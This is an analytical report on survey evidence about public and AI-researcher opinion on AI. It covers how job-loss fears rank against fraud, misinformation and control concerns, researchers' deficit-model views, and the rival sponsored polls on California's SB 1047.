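This isn't necessarily wishful thinking. Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten over 20 years and everyone knows it. Everyone would then correctly tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, but the average worker would face a 10% risk spread over two decades, and many would retire before it reached them. A worker could reasonably be calm about that risk and still worry about how the job losses would affect the country.

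The share of people who fear for their own job also depends on the period the question covers and its wording. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* asked adults around New Year about the risk of AI taking their job in 2026. Its result is close to Annenberg's 28% of all adults, even though Annenberg set no time limit and included reduced hours. The Boston Fed's 10% is much lower, perhaps because workers had to be more worried before they would report it. All these figures are well below half, so a politician who says most people fear losing their own job to AI is wrong.

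### What people say in their own words

When people explain their worries about AI without a list to choose from, few mention jobs. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason, then sorted each answer into one or more categories. The most common theme, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Inaccurate information followed at 18%, then people's ability to control AI (17%) and criminal or other malicious uses (11%). New Space Economy (2025) reports that 9% mentioned job loss, or about 5% of all adults.

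The question was about risks "for society", which may have led people to think less about their own paychecks. The largest category is very broad, covering laziness, creativity and human relationships. Splitting it up would lower the top figure but would not change how many people mentioned jobs.

The 17% who mentioned control count especially against the idea that only elites worry about risks other than jobs. Pew's control category covers more than fears of rogue machines, since it includes one man who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI. But nearly twice as many people mentioned control as mentioned jobs, and they did so without a pollster suggesting it.

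Job loss has not always ranked so low. Park notes that it was one of the top reasons Americans gave for their concern about AI in 2021. Pew put that question to people who were more concerned than excited about AI, so it is not directly comparable with the 2025 question. Still, anyone who formed their impression of public opinion before ChatGPT had decent reason to think job loss was near the top.

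Jobs also rank higher among people who use AI. SmarterX reports that in December 2025 Anthropic used a version of its chatbot Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Unreliable output was the most common concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). These users are not a sample of the public, and "jobs and the economy" is a wider category than job loss.

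### Job loss beside other fears

Asking the same people about several fears in the same words is a fairer way to rank them. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey from August 2024 that asked 5,410 American adults about seven possible problems in this way. The table shows the percentages who were extremely or very concerned about each.

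| Concern about AI | Extremely | Very |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 49 | 29 |
| Misuse of personal information | 40 | 30 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 34 | 32 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 29 | 29 |
| Less connection between people | 30 | 27 |
| Job loss | 28 | 28 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 29 | 26 |

Job loss came sixth of the seven, at 56%, 22 points behind impersonation. The bottom four are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but the gap between job loss and the top three is too large for that. Another 30% were somewhat concerned about job loss, and only 13% were not too concerned or not concerned at all. The risks that worried people more were mostly everyday harms, such as fraud and false information, rather than remote or technical ones.

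The list left out some important fears, including extinction and AI systems escaping human control, so it can't show where job loss ranks among all risks. But it does show that job loss is not the top fear, because three others ranked above it by a clear margin.

Two surveys from other organizations support the same conclusion, though less directly. In Anthropic's survey of Americans about AI and work, more than half feared job loss and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Fear of job loss was therefore at most about as common as another fear. In Annenberg's survey about AI's effects on seven areas of life over the next ten years, more people expected negative effects on mental health (48%), the creative arts (43%) and relations with China (43%) than on the economy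 (38%). But "the economy" is a poor substitute for jobs, since someone could expect AI both to raise profits and to put people out of work.

### Where the public and AI experts disagree

Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. It found them by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Their answers represent only the experts who responded, because nobody knows enough about the whole profession to adjust the sample to match it.

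When asked about the next 20 years, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Among the public, 36% expected a negative effect, 27% expected equal good and harm, and 13% were not sure.

The question was also about how people work rather than whether they have jobs. Among experts, 39% expected fewer jobs, 19% expected more and about a third expected little difference. Among the public, 64% expected fewer. Some experts evidently thought AI would improve work and also reduce the number of jobs.

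Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public, and for lawyers, 38% did, compared with 23%. The public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% compared with 31%). In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

Pew asked experts only for their own predictions about jobs, so these gaps show that experts and the public disagree, not that experts misjudge what the public thinks. The gaps also do not show that the public is wrong. People who present papers at AI conferences know a lot about AI, but many of them are not economists.

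The comparison suggests one way the belief about jobs could have arisen. Job loss had the largest gap of the seven concerns, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts extremely or very concerned. A policymaker who talks to both groups could easily notice this gap and conclude that job loss is what the public fears most.

Some of the public also fears bias and catastrophe, and assuming that only experts do would be the opposite mistake. Both groups were equally concerned about bias, at 55%, and 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts.

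### Whether the belief is right

The belief is right about how much Americans worry about job loss if it refers to jobs in general. A large majority expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in 2024 more than half were highly concerned about job loss. The belief is wrong if it means that most workers fear for their own jobs, and it is also wrong about how job loss ranks among the public's concerns about AI.

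The data ranking job loss against other concerns are older than the data on how many people fear it, so job loss could have moved up the ranking since. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. If the share who were highly concerned about job loss rose by the same amount, it would now be about 63%. Job loss would then rank fourth on Pew's list, behind inaccurate information at 66%, if the other concerns had stayed the same. To rank first, it would have had to rise by more than 22 points, or concern about impersonation would have had to fall.

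A legislator who tells colleagues that voters are worried about AI and jobs is therefore right, but it would be a mistake to dismiss fraud, privacy or human control as concerns of specialists, because at least as many voters share those worries. Job loss could still be a persuasive message for campaigners even though it isn't the most common fear, since a poll of what worries people doesn't measure what moves them to act.

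## AI researchers' picture of the public, and the shared worry about misuse

AI researchers brief ministers, talk to journalists and give evidence to legislatures, so policymakers who listen to them may also pick up their mistakes about the public. The best evidence on how researchers see the public comes from a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the main results. The survey shows how researchers explain public worry and how far they share it. It didn't ask them to guess what share of people hold a view, so we can't use it to calculate a perception error.

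### Who answered

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so the UCL team made one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. The team collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related fields between January 2020 and February 2024, and e-mailed a random 99,516 of their 165,226 authors. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analyzed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and people with strong opinions about AI and society probably had more reason to finish.

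Of these researchers, 77% worked in universities or research organizations and 81% were men. They were spread across 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 11% in Britain.

To compare researchers with the public, O'Donovan and colleagues copied questions from British surveys. Most of the comparisons below use a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the British government's statistics agency. Others use the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), whose fieldwork began two weeks before ChatGPT's release. The comparisons are thus between researchers around the world in 2024 and the British public one or two years earlier. The difference in countries is less of a concern because researchers in Britain gave answers that were not substantially different from the rest. The difference in dates remains, though British opinion seems to have moved slowly.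 Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* reports that, on a different question, the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose only slightly between 2023 and 2026, to just over half.

### Blaming worry on ignorance

Scholars who study science and society use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, which implies that the remedy is to educate them. O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have often explained public mistrust this way, and that social research has found the explanation flawed. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first full report on the survey, reports that AI researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public.

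Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that university experts in the United States were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

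Researchers who agree with these statements may still know what the public thinks. Saying that the public "worries too much" is a judgment about whether the worry is justified, and a researcher who knows the polling well could still make it. Saying that the public "does not understand the risks" could even mean that people worry too little. In the survey's written answers, some researchers complained that people mistake statistical software for intelligence, while others feared that people trust AI blindly. Only a researcher who thinks that people worry *because* they don't understand holds the full deficit model.

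Researchers who are alarmed about AI can still think the public misunderstands it. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes interviews with experts who had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Most of the interviewees saw a significant gap between the mainstream understanding of AI and the reality.

Politicians sometimes talk this way too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology minister, as saying that too often in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". This is one of the few on-record statements by a senior policymaker about how the public sees technology, though Kyle was speaking about British science in general and didn't make clear whether the fear caused the misunderstanding or the reverse.

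The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* calls low trust a serious problem because it slows the spread of useful AI. In the institute's poll with Ipsos, 39% of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. This argument doesn't depend on the deficit model, because a government can consider distrust harmful and still think people have good reasons for it.

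### The same harms, very different benefits

Researchers and the British public chose from the same list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and both groups' top three were false information, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Most of the table's percentages for researchers come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The public's percentages for the two harms come from Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril*, which summarizes an article in *Nature*.

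| Answer (%) | Researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than risks | 54 | 14 |
| Benefits and risks are about equal | 33 | 43 |
| AI has more risks than benefits | 9 | 28 |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1 | 36 |
| AI could do harm through false information | 77 | 68 |
| AI could do harm through use of data without consent | 65 | 71 |

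Researchers and the public differed by 40 points on whether AI has more benefits than risks, but by only 9 points on false information, which researchers were more likely to choose, and 6 on the use of data. Both groups had the same top three concerns, including cybercrime, which 59% of researchers chose. The lists differed after that, with the public ranking worse customer service fourth and researchers ranking less social interaction fourth.

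Experts do not dismiss the public's most common fears, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of public worry. Someone who believes in the deficit model could reply that the public is ignorant of the benefits, which is closer to what Kyle said. The 36% who thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives lend this some support, since many of them may not have heard of a use they would value. But researchers may overestimate the benefits, since they chose to work on AI and many of them earn a living from it.

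Researchers' and the public's views are also more alike once undecided people are left out. When the UCL team asked which text and images AI companies may use for training, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry said only material whose creator had given explicit permission. In an earlier survey of the British public, 37% gave that answer, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of both the public and the academics wanted explicit permission, as did a slightly smaller share of industry researchers.

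### The German comparison

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* reports a similar pattern in Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a pool of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

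| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

The two groups were again further apart on AI's usefulness (20 points) than on its risks (15 points), though not by much. They agreed fairly closely about criminal use of AI. The public considered it more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity and that people will lose control of it.

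Even the experts' overall rating was slightly negative, though many of the scenarios were unpleasant. The team recruited the experts through its own contacts, publications and conferences, and encouraged them to forward the invitation, so the sample may not represent the profession.

In the German data, perceived benefits counted about twice as much as perceived risks in the public's overall judgments, and about three times as much in the experts'. Two people who weigh these differently could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it was a good thing. An information campaign could correct mistaken beliefs about AI, but there is no obvious way for it to change how much weight people give to risk.

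### Whether informed people worry less

The first half of the deficit model, that people know little about AI, is partly true. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports that 61% of British adults in a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. People can't worry about a use they have never heard of, so not knowing about this one probably makes them worry less.

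Ignorance may well increase other fears. The same article cites British focus groups in which inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media generally shaped what people assumed about military AI. It also mentions a University of Texas study in which people who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots than lost jobs or surveillance.

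Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who co-wrote the institutes' report, told the magazine that people have "nuanced views" that don't depend on technical knowledge. This is a reasonable answer to researchers who think only computer scientists can judge the risks, because a person doesn't need to know how a model works to decide that a machine shouldn't settle a benefits claim without a human checking it.

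Travis M. tested both halves of the argument in *Study Report*, a study of 403 Americans conducted in October 2025 for the organization Clearer Thinking. People who said they knew more about AI were about as concerned about it as those who said they knew less (the correlation was −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and only ten participants called themselves experts, so the study could easily have missed an effect among experts.

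In an experiment within the study, about half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each of 16 possible concerns, while the others also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer text, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that detailed descriptions distort polls less than one might fear, at least when each risk gets its own description. The result is weaker evidence against the deficit model, because the descriptions were mostly about dangers. To test whether education reassures people, researchers would also have to give them accurate information about benefits and safeguards.

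Other research links knowledge of AI to both more positive and more negative views of it. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more concerned about particular risks or uses. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, and another in which people familiar with AI trusted it more.

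Experience with AI doesn't seem to have reassured people much either. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, Jack Stilgoe, who also worked on the UCL survey, says even the heaviest users of AI are ambivalent about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. People viewed them more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

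### What worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One person sorted each of the 3,718 answers into up to three categories agreed with colleagues. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) than existential risk (3.4%). That result supports the team's claim about the deficit model better than the agree-or-disagree questions do.

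O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% to challenge the field of AI safety, which they think focuses too much on long-term and speculative risks. But researchers were asked only for their greatest worry, so the 3% doesn't measure how many take extinction seriously. Similarly, the 4% of Americans who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction doesn't measure how many were concerned that AI could cause it.

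The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team categorized the answers. Separate categories covered worries about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values (4.0%), very advanced AI (2.0%), AI being unsafe in some unspecified way (1.6%), and people losing power to machines (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since some answers fell into several categories. Adding malicious use, misinformation, manipulation and fraud in the same way gives at most 22%. Misuse is still ahead, but by less than two to one instead of three to one.

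Asking researchers directly about extinction has its own problems. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. The UCL team's open question avoids this problem, but Tech Brew points out that its respondents answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. More of them might name loss of control now.

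Even specialists use the word "misuse" vaguely. The UCL team used it for incorrect or inappropriate use and put deliberate harm under "malicious use". Yet its sample answer for misuse mentions a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few researchers described a specific use. A minister who hears that misuse is researchers' main worry may therefore think of criminals, when some researchers meant armies, companies or careless users.

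### Misuse in American surveys

Clearer Thinking's survey of 16 concerns is the most detailed recent ranking of Americans' fears about AI. Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, meaning surveillance and repression by governments or other powerful groups. Jobs came fourth, handing more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) thirteenth. The top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but many neighboring items were too close to rank reliably. The sample was also small and came from an online platform for research participants.

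All three top concerns involve people using AI against other people. This fits with Pew's 2024 ranking, in which impersonation came first, and with Quinnipiac's finding that most people worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. However, a legislator who responds to fear of misuse by giving the police better AI tools might address the second concern but aggravate the third, authoritarian control.

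Participants who were more concerned than average about one item tended to be more concerned about all the others, so they didn't divide neatly into those who fear fraud and those who fear superintelligence. A single general level of worry accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Average concern was at least "somewhat concerned" for every item except suffering by AI systems. An advocate who campaigns against scams therefore probably reaches many of the same people as one who campaigns against superintelligence, but with a message that worries them a little more.

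Misuse is less clearly the top worry when people answer in their own words. In Pew's 2025 survey, 27% of the people who rated AI's risks as high mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections. Between 18% and 29% mentioned inaccurate information, malicious uses or both, depending on how many mentioned both. Some of those who mentioned inaccurate information were presumably thinking of chatbot errors that nobody intended, so the share who feared misuse was probably lower.

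*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023, a list that includes executives, academics and political advisers. The public's top fear was AI getting out of control, while the influential people emphasized regulation. But the two groups weren't answering the same questions, because the public responded on an interactive website and the influential people's views came from magazine interviews about their own work. The paper also suggests that the influential people talk about regulation to distract from their interest in making money, which the interviews can't establish.

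### Whether advocates and policymakers underrate misuse

Public debate may well overlook the fear of misuse, because arguments about AI so often set extinction against jobs. TechRadar, for example, underrated this fear when it claimed that most people's biggest fear is job replacement. But nobody has shown that advocates or policymakers in general make this mistake, and the UCL results suggest that researchers who advise them would raise much the same harms the public worries about.

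Lawmakers' silence about fraud or false information would be poor evidence that they misperceive public opinion. Lawmakers who know that constituents fear AI scams may say nothing because they think existing laws and the police can deal with them. Campaigners may say little about fraud because hardly anyone defends it, so they have no opponent.

Researchers could test the idea by showing legislators, campaigners and AI researchers the list of harms the British public chose from and asking what share of people picked each one. Projection and the deficit model predict different mistakes. An AI researcher who assumes the public thinks like the profession would be roughly right about the main harms but would greatly overestimate how many people see more benefits than risks. One who considers the public ignorant might expect it to fear science-fiction scenarios, and so underestimate its worry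 about data and cybercrime.

Even then, the results would be easy to misread, because guesswork could look like a tendency to underestimate public concern about misuse. Someone who has no idea what the public thinks may guess 50% for everything, which would be 28 points too low on impersonation (78% in Pew's 2024 survey) but only 6 points too low on job loss (56%). A fairer test would compare two beliefs that are about equally common, such as high concern about misuse of personal information (70% in 2024) and the expectation that AI will reduce the number of jobs (71% in 2026). The test would need up-to-date figures for both. If lawmakers then guessed 70% for jobs and 50% for personal information, they would be underestimating public concern about misuse.

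## Rival polls on California's AI safety bill, 2024

Advocates also commission polls and show them to policymakers. In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill both did this, and each side said voters agreed with it.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and test whether it could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarized in April also created the Frontier Model Division, a state body to oversee AI development. Wiener dropped the division on August 15, though a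 smaller state board remained. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The polls in order

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, paid for the first poll through its lobbying arm. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters from May 18 to 22 for the poll, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The question described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful new AI systems before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "shutting down the power grid", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The question mentioned no costs or objections. Support was 77% and rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the bill's provisions.

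The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians online on July 9. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides. Supporters said future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Opponents said supporters were "fear mongering" and that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small developers. Of the respondents, 59% favored the bill and 20% opposed it. In a second AIPI poll of 1,000 voters on August 4 and 5, 65% were in favor and 25% against.

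The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, hired the firm Bold Decision to survey 1,005 likely voters from August 9 to 12. Rosenblatt (2024) lists the questions in order in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Before mentioning the bill, the pollster told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. In the next question, the pollster said that SB 1047 would create a new regulatory agency, that small startups could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive investment and jobs away. The question didn't mention safety or include any argument for the bill. With this wording, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

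Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect on August 28, the day of the state Assembly's vote, that a third AIPI poll had just found 70% support.

Economic Security Project Action, an affiliate of another co-sponsor, then commissioned a national poll. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) surveyed 1,136 registered voters from September 11 to 13 and found 78% in favor of the bill and 12% against. When YouGov asked what Newsom should do, 80% chose signing the bill and 20% chose rejecting it; the published answers don't include "not sure." The group presented these results as in line with Binder's 77% in its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But YouGov described the bill in almost exactly the same words as Binder, so the match is weak evidence that either figure is right.

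Researchers at the University of Southern California and two other California universities, who had no stake in the bill, surveyed 1,685 likely voters from September 12 to 25. They found 57% in favor and 15% against.

The table also includes a joint poll by AIPI and an opponent of the bill. The last column leaves out people who were undecided or neutral.

| Who was behind the poll | Dates in 2024 | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support among people with an opinion (%) |
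|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | May 18–22 | 77 | not given | – |
| AIPI | July 9 | 59 | 20 | 75 |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 65 | 25 | 72 |
| Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 28 | 46 | 38 |
| Economic Security Project Action (national) | September 11–13 | 78 | 12 | 87 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 62 | 25 | 71 |
| Three universities | September 12–25 | 57 | 15 | 79 |

Support rose six points and opposition rose five in the month between AIPI's first two polls, because far fewer people said they weren't sure. Among people with an opinion, the share in support fell slightly.

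### What the wording changed

As far as their published results show, none of these pollsters randomly assigned different wordings to respondents, so differences in samples or dates could explain part of the gap between any two polls. But a gap as large as that between 77% and 28% must be mostly due to wording.

Mentioning drawbacks did not by itself turn people against the bill. AIPI's July question said that companies might leave California, one of the Chamber's main arguments, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The Chamber told its respondents about drawbacks but not what the bill was for. It also told them that small startups could face huge fines, although few could spend $100 million on training one model. A Chamber representative told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill, which is a fair defense of mentioning fines but not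 of saying that small startups could face them.

The mention of a new agency was more defensible, because the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when the Chamber's pollster did the interviews. The division was also less popular than safety requirements. In AIPI's July poll, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced AI, but only 53% supported creating the division. But Wiener had removed the division by the time the Chamber publicized its result, just before the final votes.

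Wiener called the Chamber's question a "push poll" that described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a fake survey used to spread a message to huge numbers of people. The Chamber's poll was a real survey with a loaded question. A Democratic strategist not involved with the bill told Lovely it was surprising that opposition reached only 46% with such a question.

The polls also differed on whether California should act at all. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI policies are "best addressed" at the federal level and 25% said the state level. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. Someone who thinks a federal law would be best, but would accept a state law in the meantime, could honestly choose the federal level in the first poll and California in the second.

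The order of the arguments can also affect people's answers, since they may remember the last one best or judge the others by the first. AIPI (2024) put supporters' arguments first in its July poll, while the joint poll put opponents' first. The usual remedy is to give each order to half the sample. Without that, nobody can tell how much the order changed these results.

### The joint poll

Opponents of the bill had criticized AIPI's earlier polls, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who was skeptical of regulating AI. Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and wrote a newsletter on AI policy, though AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* calls him an economist in its headline. Colson and Ball surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through online panels on September 13 and 14.

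Their first question gave the bill's full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It said developers of large models would have to follow safety protocols, conduct audits and certify their compliance. It also mentioned the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons came last. Of the respondents, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

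Colson and Ball then asked respondents which side's arguments they agreed with more, and asked again after naming some of the people and organizations on each side.

| Who sided with the bill's supporters (%) | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | All voters siding with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 | 68 | 53 | 25 |
| Agree more with which arguments | 54 | 61 | 46 | 28 |
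| Agree more with which named side | 48 | 50 | 47 | 33 |

The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15. Between the first question and the last, support fell 18 points among Democrats but only six among Republicans. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, while the named supporters included Elon Musk. These names probably explain much of the difference between the parties, but the question also repeated arguments about innovation and startups, so the effect of the names isn't clear.

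Under this design, a sponsor cannot choose the wording alone. Ball and Colson could each object to anything that seemed false or loaded, which makes it hard for either to dismiss the result. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, describes the poll as a collaboration "between both sides". But Ball did not represent the Chamber of Commerce or the technology companies. Ball was also a fairly moderate opponent, who said on the Lawfare podcast after the veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea.

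Ball's choice of arguments may have affected the results. The first question did not mention jobs, fines or companies leaving California. Its argument about concentrated power may have been less persuasive, since 54% of voters said in another question that they worried more about bad actors using AI, compared with 31% who worried more about power concentrating in large technology companies. A business lobbyist would probably have insisted on different arguments, but AIPI had used some of the business arguments in July and found a similar balance of opinion.

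### Opinions formed during the interview

Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill, and agreeing on a fair description of it does not solve that problem. No poll seems to have measured how many had heard of it. The Chamber's pollster asked only how much voters had heard recently about AI in general, and 87% said "a lot" or "some".

The polls do give a rough limit on how many voters can have had a firm view. At most 28% can have supported the bill however a pollster described it, because only 28% did with the Chamber's wording. At most 15% can have opposed it under every description, because only 15% did in the university poll. The remaining 57% or more either had no opinion or would have changed their answer with the wording. (This assumes that the samples represent the same voters and that few people changed their minds between August and September. Sampling error could move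 the figure by a few points.)

In the university poll, about 28% of voters were undecided on SB 1047. Nearly a third were undecided on Proposition 33, a rent control measure they were about to vote on, with 37% in favor and 33% against, according to *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Voters are unlikely to have known more about a technical bill in the legislature than about a measure on their own ballots. Many probably had no view of SB 1047 until the interviewer described it, and then found the description easy to agree with.

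An opinion formed during an interview can still reflect an existing attitude. In Binder's poll, 66% of voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety, and 25% did. People who distrust the companies will tend to support a law that requires safety tests, and they might well have supported SB 1047 if they had learned about it from the news. So the joint poll is decent evidence of how Californians would react to a short, balanced summary. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would hold that view after months of advertising, or whether they would notice that the governor had vetoed the bill. The same caution applies to later polls on state bills, such as a Massachusetts poll in which voters generally supported nine regulatory steps that the pollster described to them (GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026)).

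### What politicians and campaigners claimed

When the Assembly passed the bill, Scott Wiener's office said polls had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support". In the same press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said "the vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. AIPI's *New Poll* had gone further in July, calling 59% support a "decisive public mandate".

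These claims were right about the direction of opinion but overstated the level of support. The two most trustworthy polls put it at 57% to 62%, which is a clear majority but not a vast one. "Mandate" was the least justified word, because it implies that voters had asked for the bill. In the July poll itself, 34% weren't sure whether Newsom should sign it, and 47% said their representative's support for it would make no difference to their vote.

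The evidence was also weaker when Wiener made the claim than it later became. As of the end of August, every published poll showing support for the bill had come from a co-sponsor or AIPI. The joint poll followed in September, and the university poll came out on September 30, the day after the veto.

The Chamber had less evidence for its claims. Rosenblatt's memo says voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 may hamper innovation and harm the economy, but none of the five questions in the memo asked whether respondents had that concern. The pollster told respondents about these risks and then asked whether they supported the bill.

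Governor Newsom seems to have made no clear claim about what Californians thought of SB 1047. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that his decision depended on "who the last person on the call was", and that the bill had "divided so many folks" (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). If "folks" meant voters, this understated how one-sided their poll answers were, but he probably meant the people who had been lobbying his office. At a technology conference on September 17, he worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry and said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024)). In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and not by how risky their uses were.

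The veto is poor evidence that Newsom misread the public. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, so a veto may have seemed the safer choice. Newsom could have vetoed the bill for that reason while knowing that most voters polled about it supported it.

### How far a single sponsored poll could mislead

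If the university poll is roughly right, a lawmaker who saw only the Chamber's result would have underestimated support by 29 points and thought that opponents outnumbered supporters. One who saw only Binder's would have overestimated support by 20 points but been right about which side had the majority. Some sponsored polls are more reliable than others. Among people with an opinion, support was 38% in the Chamber's poll and between 71% and 87% in every other poll that published enough detail to calculate it.

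A lawmaker could not have learned the reason for that difference from the percentages alone. The Chamber got its result into POLITICO's California newsletter just before the final votes, but at first it did not publish the full questions. Without them, readers could not judge how the wording might have affected the result of 46% against and 28% in favor. Sponsors can also withhold disappointing polls, so the ones they publish are likely to favor their side even when the wording is fair.

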